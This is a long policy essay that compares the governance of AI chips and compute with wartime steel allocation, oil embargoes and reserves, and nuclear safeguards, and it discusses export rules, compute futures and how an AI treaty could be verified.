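Chipmakers choose their customers and ration AI chips mostly by price. The American government does not allocate chips among domestic users the way the War Production Board allocated steel. Governments intervene in limited ways, by giving researchers access to public computers, subsidising factories and attaching conditions to exports.

Public compute programmes are small compared with private ones. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each about as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation it would take about a year and a half to perform 10^26 FLOP. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The fund is a small fraction of what five American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. A public computer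 can help a university group that cannot afford its own cluster, but it gives the government little influence over who else gets chips.

Chip subsidies are closer to the steel policies of postwar Europe, because they pay for new capacity. In July 2025 the United States raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of the investment. In August it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. The European Commission reviews state aid within the European Union, but no authority has the same power over American, Chinese and Japanese subsidies. If these countries all build for the same customers, they could end up with too many factories, as Europe did with steel.

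Priority for domestic buyers has come mostly through export rules. In October 2025 the US Senate passed a proposal that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries such as China, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December. A weaker version took effect on 15 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A company that wants to sell chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to China must certify that the United States has enough supply and that making the chips will not take foundry capacity away from American users.

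This resembles the first steps of the Controlled Materials Plan, except that the seller both reports the shortage and profits from the sale. The War Production Board had trouble getting accurate reports even from government agencies. The office that allocated aluminium to aircraft makers overstated its needs and for a time kept what amounted to a "double set of books", according to sources that Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite.

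The Commerce Department has also considered requiring foreign buyers who plan clusters of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The United Arab Emirates had already agreed to invest one dollar there for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home.

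### Where the comparison with steel breaks down

For both steel and chips, production capacity matters more than existing stock. Steel mills and advanced chip factories are few, large and slow to build, so a government cannot quickly raise their output by much. Controlling chip factories also soon gives a government control over the stock of chips. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, at least 70% of what exists at the end of that year is new.

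The same growth makes a fixed allotment nearly useless. A tonne of steel was about as useful to a shipyard in 1945 as in 1943, and the estimated supply of carbon steel rose by only 4% between the third and fourth quarters of 1943. AI computing capacity has been growing by about 35% a quarter. At that rate, it would more than double in eight months, the time between the announcement of the Controlled Materials Plan and its full operation. The plan then lasted until the end of the war, ten quarters in all by the official count. After ten quarters of such growth, a fixed set of chips that started as 10% of the world total would make up only about 0.5% of it.

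Old steel technology also stayed useful longer. In 1966, French firms needed 16.4 hours of labour to make a ton of steel, compared with 10.0 for Italian firms, according to Alter and Steinberg, but the French firms stayed in business with state help. Planners could set a target for the next year without worrying that the product would be out of date by then.

Chips are also easier to reassign than steel. Once steel is part of a ship, nobody can use it for a tank, but a cloud company can give a chip to a different customer within minutes. A government that rationed compute could therefore change its allocations quickly. But it would have to ration hours of use as well as chips, and checking what those hours were used for would be much harder.

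Wartime planners did have to deal with one fast-changing technology, aircraft. The United States went through 16 aircraft production schedules between January 1942 and July 1945 as newer models became heavier and faster. The Board could ration aluminium throughout, because a pound of aluminium was the same in every model. The nearest equivalent for AI chips may be the silicon wafer, and the January 2026 rule comes close to treating it that way by protecting foundry capacity. A wafer is a steadier unit than a chip, but each new generation of manufacturing still gets more computation out of it.

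## Oil: embargoes, reserves and the power of suppliers

The War Production Board allocated steel made in American mills. Oil usually poses a different problem, because many of the countries that need it most have to buy it abroad. Suppliers can refuse to sell to one country or cut output for everyone, and buyers can protect themselves by stockpiling oil.

In *Digital oil*, a policy paper in *International Affairs*, Russell and McGravey (2025) argue that oil is a better guide to chips and AI than nuclear development, the more common comparison. Private companies develop chips and AI, and people use them throughout the economy, so governments have to work through a market. Drawing on the policies and laws with which the United States shaped the oil trade, they call for domestic rules to keep the market stable and international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips. How far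 the oil policies would work for chips depends on how similar the two goods are.

### The cut-off of Japan in 1941

In 1941 Japan was at war in China and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. The American government had begun to restrict supplies a year earlier. In July 1940 it limited exports of aviation fuel rated 87 octane or higher, so Japanese buyers ordered 86-octane fuel, which their aircraft could use. (Nvidia's H800 was a similar response to a numerical limit.)

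Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, and on 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oil fields of the East Indies, took similar steps. The freeze did not formally ban oil sales, and Japan could still apply for export licences. But Japan also needed permission to spend its frozen dollars, which the officials in charge, led by Dean Acheson of the State Department, never gave. By September the freeze amounted to a full embargo.

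Japan had enough oil in storage for about two years of peacetime use, and less if it went to war. On 6 September its leaders agreed to complete preparations for war by late October while talks continued. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and seized the East Indies oil fields early in 1942.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a full oil embargo. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued that he wanted to keep some oil flowing, and that Acheson and his colleagues turned a flexible measure into an embargo. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt accepted the embargo knowingly, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded.

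They also dispute how much the embargo contributed to the war. On 2 July, before the freeze, Japan's leaders had already decided to advance south, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. But their hurry that autumn is hard to explain without oil, since the navy warned that every month of talks left it with less fuel. The embargo probably hastened a war that Japan was already willing to risk.

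Chips, unlike oil, aren't consumed when they are used, so an embargo only stops a country from getting new ones. DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s, for example, kept working after the American controls took effect. The target's computing power doesn't shrink much for several years, but it falls behind as other countries' computing power grows. This puts less pressure on a government than dwindling oil supplies would, although a government that expects to be further behind every year may still prefer to act early.

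Chip production would also be harder to capture than oil fields. Japan got oil out of the East Indies within months of seizing them. An army that seized TSMC's factories in Taiwan would still need ASML, in the Netherlands, to supply parts and servicing for the lithography machines.

### The Arab embargo of 1973–74

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. On 17 October Arab oil producers agreed to cut production by at least 5% a month until Israel withdrew from the territory it had occupied in 1967. When President Richard Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, Saudi Arabia and other producers stopped all oil shipments to the United States, and later to the Netherlands.

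The shortage was worst in December 1973, when the market lacked about 4.4 million barrels a day, or around 9% of the non-communist world's previous supply. The official price of Gulf crude rose from $3.01 a barrel in early October to $11.65 on 1 January 1974.

The ban on selling to the United States did little by itself, because international oil companies sent Arab oil to countries that could still receive it and diverted oil from Iran, Venezuela and elsewhere to the Americans and the Dutch. The shortage therefore spread fairly evenly. The cut in total production did the damage, including to neutral countries. Prices also rose because demand had been growing quickly, American wells had no spare capacity left, and Iran, which took no part in the embargo, pushed hard for the December increase. The Arab producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974, while Israel still held most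 of the occupied territory.

For chips, the relative effectiveness of the two measures is reversed. A ban on one country is more effective than it was for oil, because no large pool of equivalent chips exists outside the control of the United States and its allies. The targeted country can still get some computing power through smuggling and remote access.

A general cut in production would take much longer to hurt. If factories delivered 9% fewer new chips for a whole year, world computing capacity would grow to 3.09 times its starting level, instead of 3.3 times at the recent growth rate. That is about 6% less capacity, and the world would reach 3.3 times roughly three weeks late. Prices could still jump, but existing data centres would keep running even if production in Taiwan stopped completely, whereas the oil shortfall in 1973 left people without fuel that winter.

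### How oil reserves work

The industrial importers responded to the crisis by founding the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. Net exporters are exempt.

The IEA sets a country's stockholding obligation at 90 times its average daily net imports over the previous calendar year. It then deducts 10% from the country's stocks to account for inaccessible oil, such as the residue at the bottom of tanks. A country with net imports of a million barrels of crude a day therefore needs about 100 million barrels in storage.

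The government can own this oil, set up an agency to hold it, or require companies to keep it. A company without enough oil can buy a "ticket" from one with a surplus. The seller charges a fee to set the oil aside, usually for three months at a time, and the buyer gets the right to buy it in a crisis.

When a serious disruption occurs, IEA staff estimate how much supply is missing and how much commercial stock and spare production could replace it. The members expect to decide on a response within a couple of days. Each member contributes in proportion to its share of the group's oil consumption. Governments can also ration fuel or raise production. The IEA says the system is meant for short interruptions and not for controlling prices.

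IEA members are now carrying out their sixth and largest release of oil reserves. A war in the Middle East that began on 28 February 2026 cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than 10% of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait in 2025. On 11 March the 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels. They had released 183 million in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). A later country-by-country list from the IEA (2026) puts the pledges at 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. Canada and Mexico, which as net exporters have no stockholding obligation, pledged extra production instead.

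The original 400 million barrels would replace only 20 days of normal traffic through the strait. By 13 November members had released 349 million, according to *وكالة الطاقة الدولية*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, and the rest was due by late February 2027. Releases since March averaged about 1.4 million barrels a day, or 7% of the normal flow. Diesel was still close to record prices in many markets.

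The reserves have reduced the shortage but not ended it, and the IEA said in March that reopening the strait mattered more. Members can keep releasing oil for some time, though. They still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks in early October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). The American reserve is in poorer shape. Occhino (2026), in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*, reports a federal watchdog's warning that it is ageing and shrinking and has no target size.

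### A reserve of chips

If a government stockpiled AI chips equal to 10% of the world's computing capacity, and world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the stockpile's share after *t* years would be 10% ÷ 3.3^*t*. The table compares this with an oil reserve equal to 10% of a year's world consumption, assuming consumption grows by 1% a year.

| Years in storage | Chip reserve as a share of world capacity | Oil reserve as a share of annual world consumption |
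|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 9.7% |

To get back to 10% after three years, the government would need almost 36 times as much computing power as it had stored, while an oil reserve would need 3% more oil.

The share is the right measure for a country that wants to compete in building the best models, but it exaggerates the loss for one that only wants to keep existing services running. A tax office that needs 1,000 chips to run a model today could run the same model on the same chips in 2029. But storing chips means giving up their use during their most valuable years, and storing oil involves no comparable loss.

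In the 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht points out that a country can build a petroleum reserve but cannot stockpile tokens, the output of AI models, so any interruption hurts immediately. A country that rents all its computing power from abroad is in the same position as an oil importer whose reserve covers zero days of imports.

Tickets would work better for chips than storage would. A government could pay data centres on its own territory for the right to take over part of their capacity in an emergency. Until then, the owners would keep earning money from the chips and replace them as they aged. Delivery would also be much faster than with oil, because reassigning a chip takes only minutes.

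### Can data centres make an oil state?

The Gulf states have experience living off a resource that other countries need, and they have cheap energy and plenty of money. In May 2025 the American government announced a deal that would let G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, buy and run large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips. According to Van de Graaf's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), OpenAI and its partners are planning a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover 10 square miles and use as much power as five nuclear reactors produce.

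Leicht asks whether any country can become an "AI oil state" this way. Such a state could earn money by renting out its chips and push up prices by holding some back. It could gain influence by rescuing a large economy that had neglected AI, much as Qatar gained influence in Germany when Russian gas stopped. In an extreme crisis between the United States and China, it could change sides and take its imported chips with it.

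All of this requires scale. Leicht noted that a major oil power of the 2010s controlled around 5% of world production. He estimated that the Emirates might have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and as many as 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5% to 10% of the world total. He called this the best case. The European Union's gigafactories and France's own projects together would reach perhaps 2%. Most other middle powers were planning between 100,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, often without having decided how to use them.

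Even the Emirati figure now looks high. At the current growth rate, the world total will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents in January 2027, and 2 million would be 4% of that. Deliveries also depend on American permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s for each of two companies, G42 and the Saudi state-backed Humain. The American and Emirati governments had discussed 500,000 chips a year for the Emirates.

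Saudi Arabia could stop selling oil in 1973 because it owned the oil. The Emirates' computing power comes from American-designed chips, so if the Emirates withheld it, the United States could refuse to send more. Without new chips, the Emirates' share of world capacity would fall by 70% in a year. The Emirates could still do serious damage once by switching sides to China, since 2 million H100-equivalents might matter a good deal to China at the right moment.

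Leicht sees a lasting advantage for the Gulf in its ability to get chips running. Western countries may have chips that they cannot connect because of slow permits, weak grids or local opposition. He expects the Emirates to become the place that can take delivery of H100s and plug them in. That is a good business and gives the country some influence, but it is more like owning a large refinery than an oil field.

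### China's hold on minerals

Chips depend on raw materials that China can withhold. China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, according to Van de Graaf. Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, including those in server cooling fans. China has similar control over gallium and germanium, two other metals used in advanced circuits. It restricted exports of both in 2023, and of tungsten, indium, molybdenum and other metals from late 2024.

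In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced a much wider system that resembled the American chip rules. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and officials would review uses in advanced chips case by case.

Three weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The truce left the April licence requirements in place, so foreign buyers of those seven metals still needed Beijing's approval in 2026.

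China thus used minerals to win a concession on export controls, though the restrictions on advanced AI chips stayed. The threat will probably weaken if importers prepare for it. Gallium can be stored for years without becoming less useful, and the amounts needed are small. Data centres may account for little more than a tenth of gallium demand in 2030. Other countries can also build refineries, although this takes years and China can undercut them on price in the meantime.

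The oil comparison holds up well here, and so does Russell and McGravey's proposal for international bodies to oversee trade in raw materials. A group of importers could copy the IEA's stockholding rule almost word for word. Persuading China to join a body that oversees access to its exports would be much harder.

### Trading compute as a commodity

Oil still reached the countries targeted by the 1973 ban because one cargo of crude can usually replace another. If computing power became equally interchangeable, a ban on one buyer would be harder to enforce. Financial exchanges have been trying to create a market in interchangeable computing power. Terry Duffy, head of the exchange operator CME Group, said in a May release, "Compute is the new oil of the 21st century" (CME Group, 2026).

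CME planned to begin trading two futures contracts on 5 October 2026, according to an August release from CME Group (2026). A futures contract is an agreement made now and settled later, in this case at a price linked to the cost of renting a chip. One contract would follow the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 and the other that of the newer B200, and each would represent a month's rent. An AI developer worried about rising rents could buy a contract, and if rents rose, the profit on it would offset the higher bills.

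The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, gave the preliminary view in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that compute may not yet be interchangeable, standardised or widely traded enough for derivatives contracts. Buyers and sellers negotiate most prices privately, and an hour on the same chip can cost very different amounts depending on the provider, region and contract. A few large cloud companies might also be able to move the index that determines a contract's payout. Ornn, a firm working with the exchange operator ICE on a rival product, says it builds its index only from completed trades, according to Markets Media's *Compute becomes currency of the AI age*. That would prevent a cloud company from moving the index through advertised prices alone, but the company could still make trades in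 order to move it.

Older markets have solved some of these problems. Crude oil comes in grades, and exchanges adjust prices for quality. Electricity has futures even though utilities cannot store it in bulk, and the CFTC cites it as a precedent. Compute is harder to standardise in two ways. Ten thousand H100s can train a large model if they share one fast network, but not if they are scattered over a hundred sites. The price of a single chip-hour does not reflect this difference, which matters most to the largest buyers. Chips also go out of date, so an exchange would have to replace its H100 contract every few years, whereas a grade of crude stays the same.

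No exchange had clearly begun trading compute futures by mid-November 2026. CME missed its October date, and on 11 November 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese summary of a *Financial Times* report, said the CFTC had extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading could start in early 2027 at the soonest. A week later, the exchanges Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026). Kalshi, a prediction market, may be an exception. Duffy complained in August that it already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*), but the November account says Kalshi had only announced plans.

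Futures alone would do little to weaken a chip embargo. The CFTC expects most of the early contracts to settle in cash, so a trader could profit from a rise in H100 rental prices without getting access to an H100. Online marketplaces that rent out chips matter more to a government trying to keep chips from a rival, because their customers get computing power.

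## Nuclear materials: accounting, inspection and the limits of the comparison

Governments track uranium and plutonium much more closely than oil. Traders may sell a cargo of oil several times while it is at sea, and few governments care which refinery receives it. In most countries that have uranium or plutonium, however, international inspectors compare the operators' records with the material on site, because one person could carry enough plutonium for a bomb.

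Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Modern plants do this in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside reactors, and reprocessing plants extract it from the spent fuel.

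### From cornering the ore to inspecting the plants

The United States and Britain first tried to keep the bomb to themselves by buying up uranium ore. In June 1944 they set up a secret joint agency, the Combined Development Trust, which bought uranium wherever it could, above all from the very rich Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, having used poorer ore from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Uranium is fairly common, and the Trust had cornered only the deposits that were already known and thought worth mining.

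In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. Baruch's plan built on an earlier version overseen by Dean Acheson and added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, so the talks failed.

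Governments eventually settled for a more modest system, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants but does not run them. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is unrelated to the IEA, which oversees oil reserves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA check. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that have made no such commitment, including the five allowed to keep their weapons.

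### How the accounting works

"Safeguards" is the IAEA's word for the checks it carries out. At a typical plant they work like this:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the plant's layout, and inspectors check that the building matches the description.
2. The operator records every batch that enters or leaves, and at intervals stops to measure everything on site.
3. Inspectors compare the records with the state's reports, count items and measure some of them. Counting alone would not be enough, because a cheating operator might install dummy fuel assemblies or borrow material from another plant for the day.
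4. Between visits, seals and cameras watch over what the inspectors have already checked. If the seal on a container is intact, nobody has to measure the contents again. A reactor core may stay under seal for 18 months.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA, in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts:

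| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has secretly built and tested everything else it needs. According to IAEA guidance quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, inspectors should be able to detect a theft in about the time it would take to convert the material. Inspectors can take longer in countries where the IAEA has concluded that there are no secret activities.

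Breakout time, a related idea, is the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. It depends on how many centrifuges the state has and how enriched its starting uranium is. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, it takes about 5,400 units to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment from natural uranium, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. It takes about 1,200 from reactor fuel enriched to 5%, if the waste is left at the natural level. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would therefore need 13 months to break out from natural uranium but only about three months from reactor fuel.

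### A material balance for a plutonium plant

For each plant, or part of a plant, the IAEA works out the difference between the books and the measured stock. It calls this "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end.

Take an imaginary reprocessing plant that starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg in spent fuel, ships out 990 kg and finds 124 kg at the end:

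MUF = (120 + 1,000 − 990) − 124 = 6 kg

A plutonium reprocessing plant can report 6 kg missing when nothing has been stolen, because solutions cling to pipes and no measurement is exact. The IAEA expects such a plant to close its material balance with a standard error of about 1% of throughput, which is 10 kg on a throughput of 1,000 kg. An operator could therefore easily report a gap of 6 kg in either direction, whether nothing or 8 kg had been stolen. To catch an 8 kg theft 95% of the time and raise a false alarm in only 5% of years without theft, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg. At 1%, that means a plant handling only about 240 kg a year.

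Closing the balance every month makes a sudden theft obvious. About 83 kg passes through the plant in a month, so the standard error is 0.8 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would be ten times that. But a thief who took 0.7 kg a month would stay within the error each time. Inspectors can add up the monthly gaps, which helps if the errors are random. It helps much less if an instrument always reads slightly high or low, because that also produces a steady drift. At a large plant, inspectors therefore have to rely heavily on seals and cameras.

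Fuel assemblies are easier to account for because they are solid objects that inspectors can count, so their material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. AI chips can also be counted, so measurement error could not explain a discrepancy in a chip registry.

### What India and Iraq changed

India never joined the NPT. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor used heavy water from the United States. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines the IAEA has circulated since 1978. An earlier committee of exporters had drawn up a "trigger list" of goods that a supplier should sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on the material involved. The new group added conditions on physical protection and resale, and special arrangements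 for exporting enrichment plants.

Iraq did join, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had not been inspecting. Iraq's accounts for its declared material could be in perfect order because it had never declared the programme.

The suppliers then extended their controls to dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 1993 the IAEA, which had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct, began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check whether they were also complete. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which states report on uranium mines and other sites outside the old rules. It also lets inspectors visit suspect places with much less political difficulty. Tips from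 national intelligence agencies help inspectors decide where to look.

Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, nor of the strongest systems for checking American and Soviet missile treaties and nuclear test bans. However, these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include undiscovered violations. The weaker system before 1997 repeatedly missed secret plants, although in each case the state abandoned the programme, or someone exposed it, before it produced a weapon.

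The regime is also much stricter with some countries than with others. According to Nuclear Engineering International, in 2024 the IAEA inspected only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, under voluntary agreements, and only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan. An agreement on AI would have to bind the United States and China above all, so the American and Soviet missile treaties are a closer precedent than the NPT. Under the stricter treaties, each side listed its missiles and their locations, and the other sent inspectors to check.

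### Is a chip uranium or a centrifuge?

Sastry and colleagues set out the comparison between compute and uranium in an appendix, stage by stage:

| Stage | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Uranium ore | Silicon and other materials |
| First process | Mining and milling | Chip fabrication |
| Intermediate product | Yellowcake, a uranium concentrate | AI chips |
| Second process | Enrichment | Training |
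| Final product | Low- or high-enriched uranium | A model below or above some level of capability |

The supply chains for nuclear materials and chips are both long and expensive, and governments can monitor them at several points. Both lead to products with peaceful and harmful uses. The chip supply chain is more concentrated. Each type of dual-use equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making chips depend on one company.

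In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues correct their own table by noting that training does not change a chip the way enrichment changes uranium. The chip processes data, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

Nuclear accounting tracks uranium because the uranium ends up in the bomb. Inspectors can use a list of centrifuges to estimate how fast a state could make bomb material, but not to determine whether it has made any. In the same way, a government with a perfect registry of AI chips could estimate how quickly another country could train a dangerous model, but not determine whether it had already trained one.

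The concept of breakout time applies well to compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. A developer that starts from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can get a useful result much sooner, much as a state that starts with reactor fuel can produce weapons-grade material sooner.

### What nuclear verification suggests for AI

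Baker asks whether states could verify a treaty on training large models with thousands of specialised chips. The method under consideration relies on mechanisms built into the chips and on inspections to check that the chips are present and nobody has tampered with them. Baker compares the likely obstacles with those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

Secrecy is one obstacle, since a government may not want foreigners to know where its data centres are, let alone go inside. But nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. AI companies would also have to trust that inspectors could not copy their models, which requires inspection methods that are not yet finished.

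Cost looks more manageable because, by Baker's rough calculations, inspecting only data centres for large-scale AI development would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards do, or less. Limiting inspections in this way works only if developers cannot get the same results with ordinary chips that the rules do not cover.

The last obstacle is that an inspectorate needs legal powers and governments willing to accept it. Baker advises starting early with an incomplete system that can grow. The strongest nuclear systems all replaced weaker ones. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

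Baker concludes that with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than problems that arms controllers have already solved. But Baker calls an obstacle manageable if any one nuclear system coped with something similar. The examples come from different treaties, while an AI treaty might have to deal with superpower secrecy and the inspection of private industry at the same time. Baker also concedes that governments care less about AI security than they did about nuclear war, and so would probably accept less intrusion and expense.

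Sastry and colleagues also warn governments not to wait for a crisis before acting on AI. The nuclear rules grew out of international crises over several decades, and the result was a patchwork. The advice is sensible, but the nuclear case gives little reason to expect governments to follow it.

### Where the comparison fails

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so border guards can find them with detectors, and inspectors can measure the radiation to work out what a container holds. A smuggled chip emits nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics. This makes chips harder to detect but does not rule out inspecting them, since missile inspectors relied mostly on simple measurements.

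Checking what chips have done is much harder. A material balance for computation would require the operator's records to assign all of a data centre's capacity to training, inference or idle time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could theoretically perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. An error of 1% of that total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again, but nobody can measure a computation after it is over.

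Inspecting the finished model does not solve this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that outside experts can repeat. There is no comparable way to find out in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that other experts would all accept.

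Model weights, the trained parameters of a model, pose another problem because anyone who has them can copy them. Sastry and colleagues see no real nuclear equivalent. Information about bomb designs has spread, but a state with a good design and no enriched uranium still has no bomb. Someone with stolen or published weights already has the trained model and doesn't have to pay for training. Copying also leaves the original in place, so an inventory check like those used for nuclear material would not reveal the theft.

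AI chips also have far more uses than highly enriched uranium. An inspector who finds a store of 90% enriched uranium can guess what it is for, because there are only a few possibilities. A single cluster of AI chips can translate documents, design drugs or look for weaknesses in another country's software, and the same model may do all three. Strict limits on AI chips would therefore affect much of the economy, while strict limits on highly enriched uranium inconvenience few people.

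The most serious difference is that physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, while no similar limit keeps the compute needed for a given AI capability from falling. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the American government has since acknowledged that 4 kg can be enough, a reduction of about a third since 1945. RAND estimates that the compute needed to reach a given AI result halves every eight months. If the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb fell at that rate, the 25 kg significant quantity would shrink to about 1.1 kg in three years.

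Enrichment became much cheaper. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that older plants needed, which makes enrichment plants easier to hide. The IAEA did not have to revise its significant quantities, because they are amounts of nuclear material, regardless of how it was produced. Compute governance has no such fixed product to measure, so it measures the process, which keeps getting more efficient.

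Sastry and colleagues accept that this will gradually weaken many of the controls they discuss. They recommend regulating only AI chips, and expect a growing number of dangerous capabilities to become possible on unregulated hardware. They think compute controls may affect when a capability spreads and who gets it first, but not whether it spreads. Governments would have to use the delay to prepare defences. Baker likewise says that any compute threshold in a treaty should change as algorithms improve.

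### Amodei, Huang and the atomic bomb

The nuclear comparison is now common in the debate over selling American chips to China. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used it at Davos in January 2026, when the American government was about to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Six days later he repeated the comparison in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagining the seller boasting, in a line quoted by Finviz, that "the missile casings are made by Boeing." He criticized the sales even though Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted.

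Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has rejected the comparison several times. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeated the Boeing line to him in April 2026, Huang called it "lunacy". Patel then compared chips to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses, and Huang replied, "It's a lousy analogy." He later said, "We're not enriched uranium," and added that China can make such chips itself.

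The following month Huang gave another reason, Tom's Hardware reported. He said that a billion people own Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family, but that he does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO on sovereign AI for countries* quotes him making a similar point earlier, about countries building their own AI infrastructure, that "no one needs atomic bombs, everyone needs AI". But in an interview with Joe Rogan, according to TechSpot, Huang compared the AI race to the Cold War and the Manhattan Project.

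Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb and has far wider uses. But most of those billion people own a graphics card for games, and the dispute is about data-centre chips in very large numbers. Nuclear rules similarly distinguish by the amount and type of material. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt gram quantities of nuclear material in scientific instruments, and the significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, but neither rule implies that a country should be free to sell highly enriched uranium.

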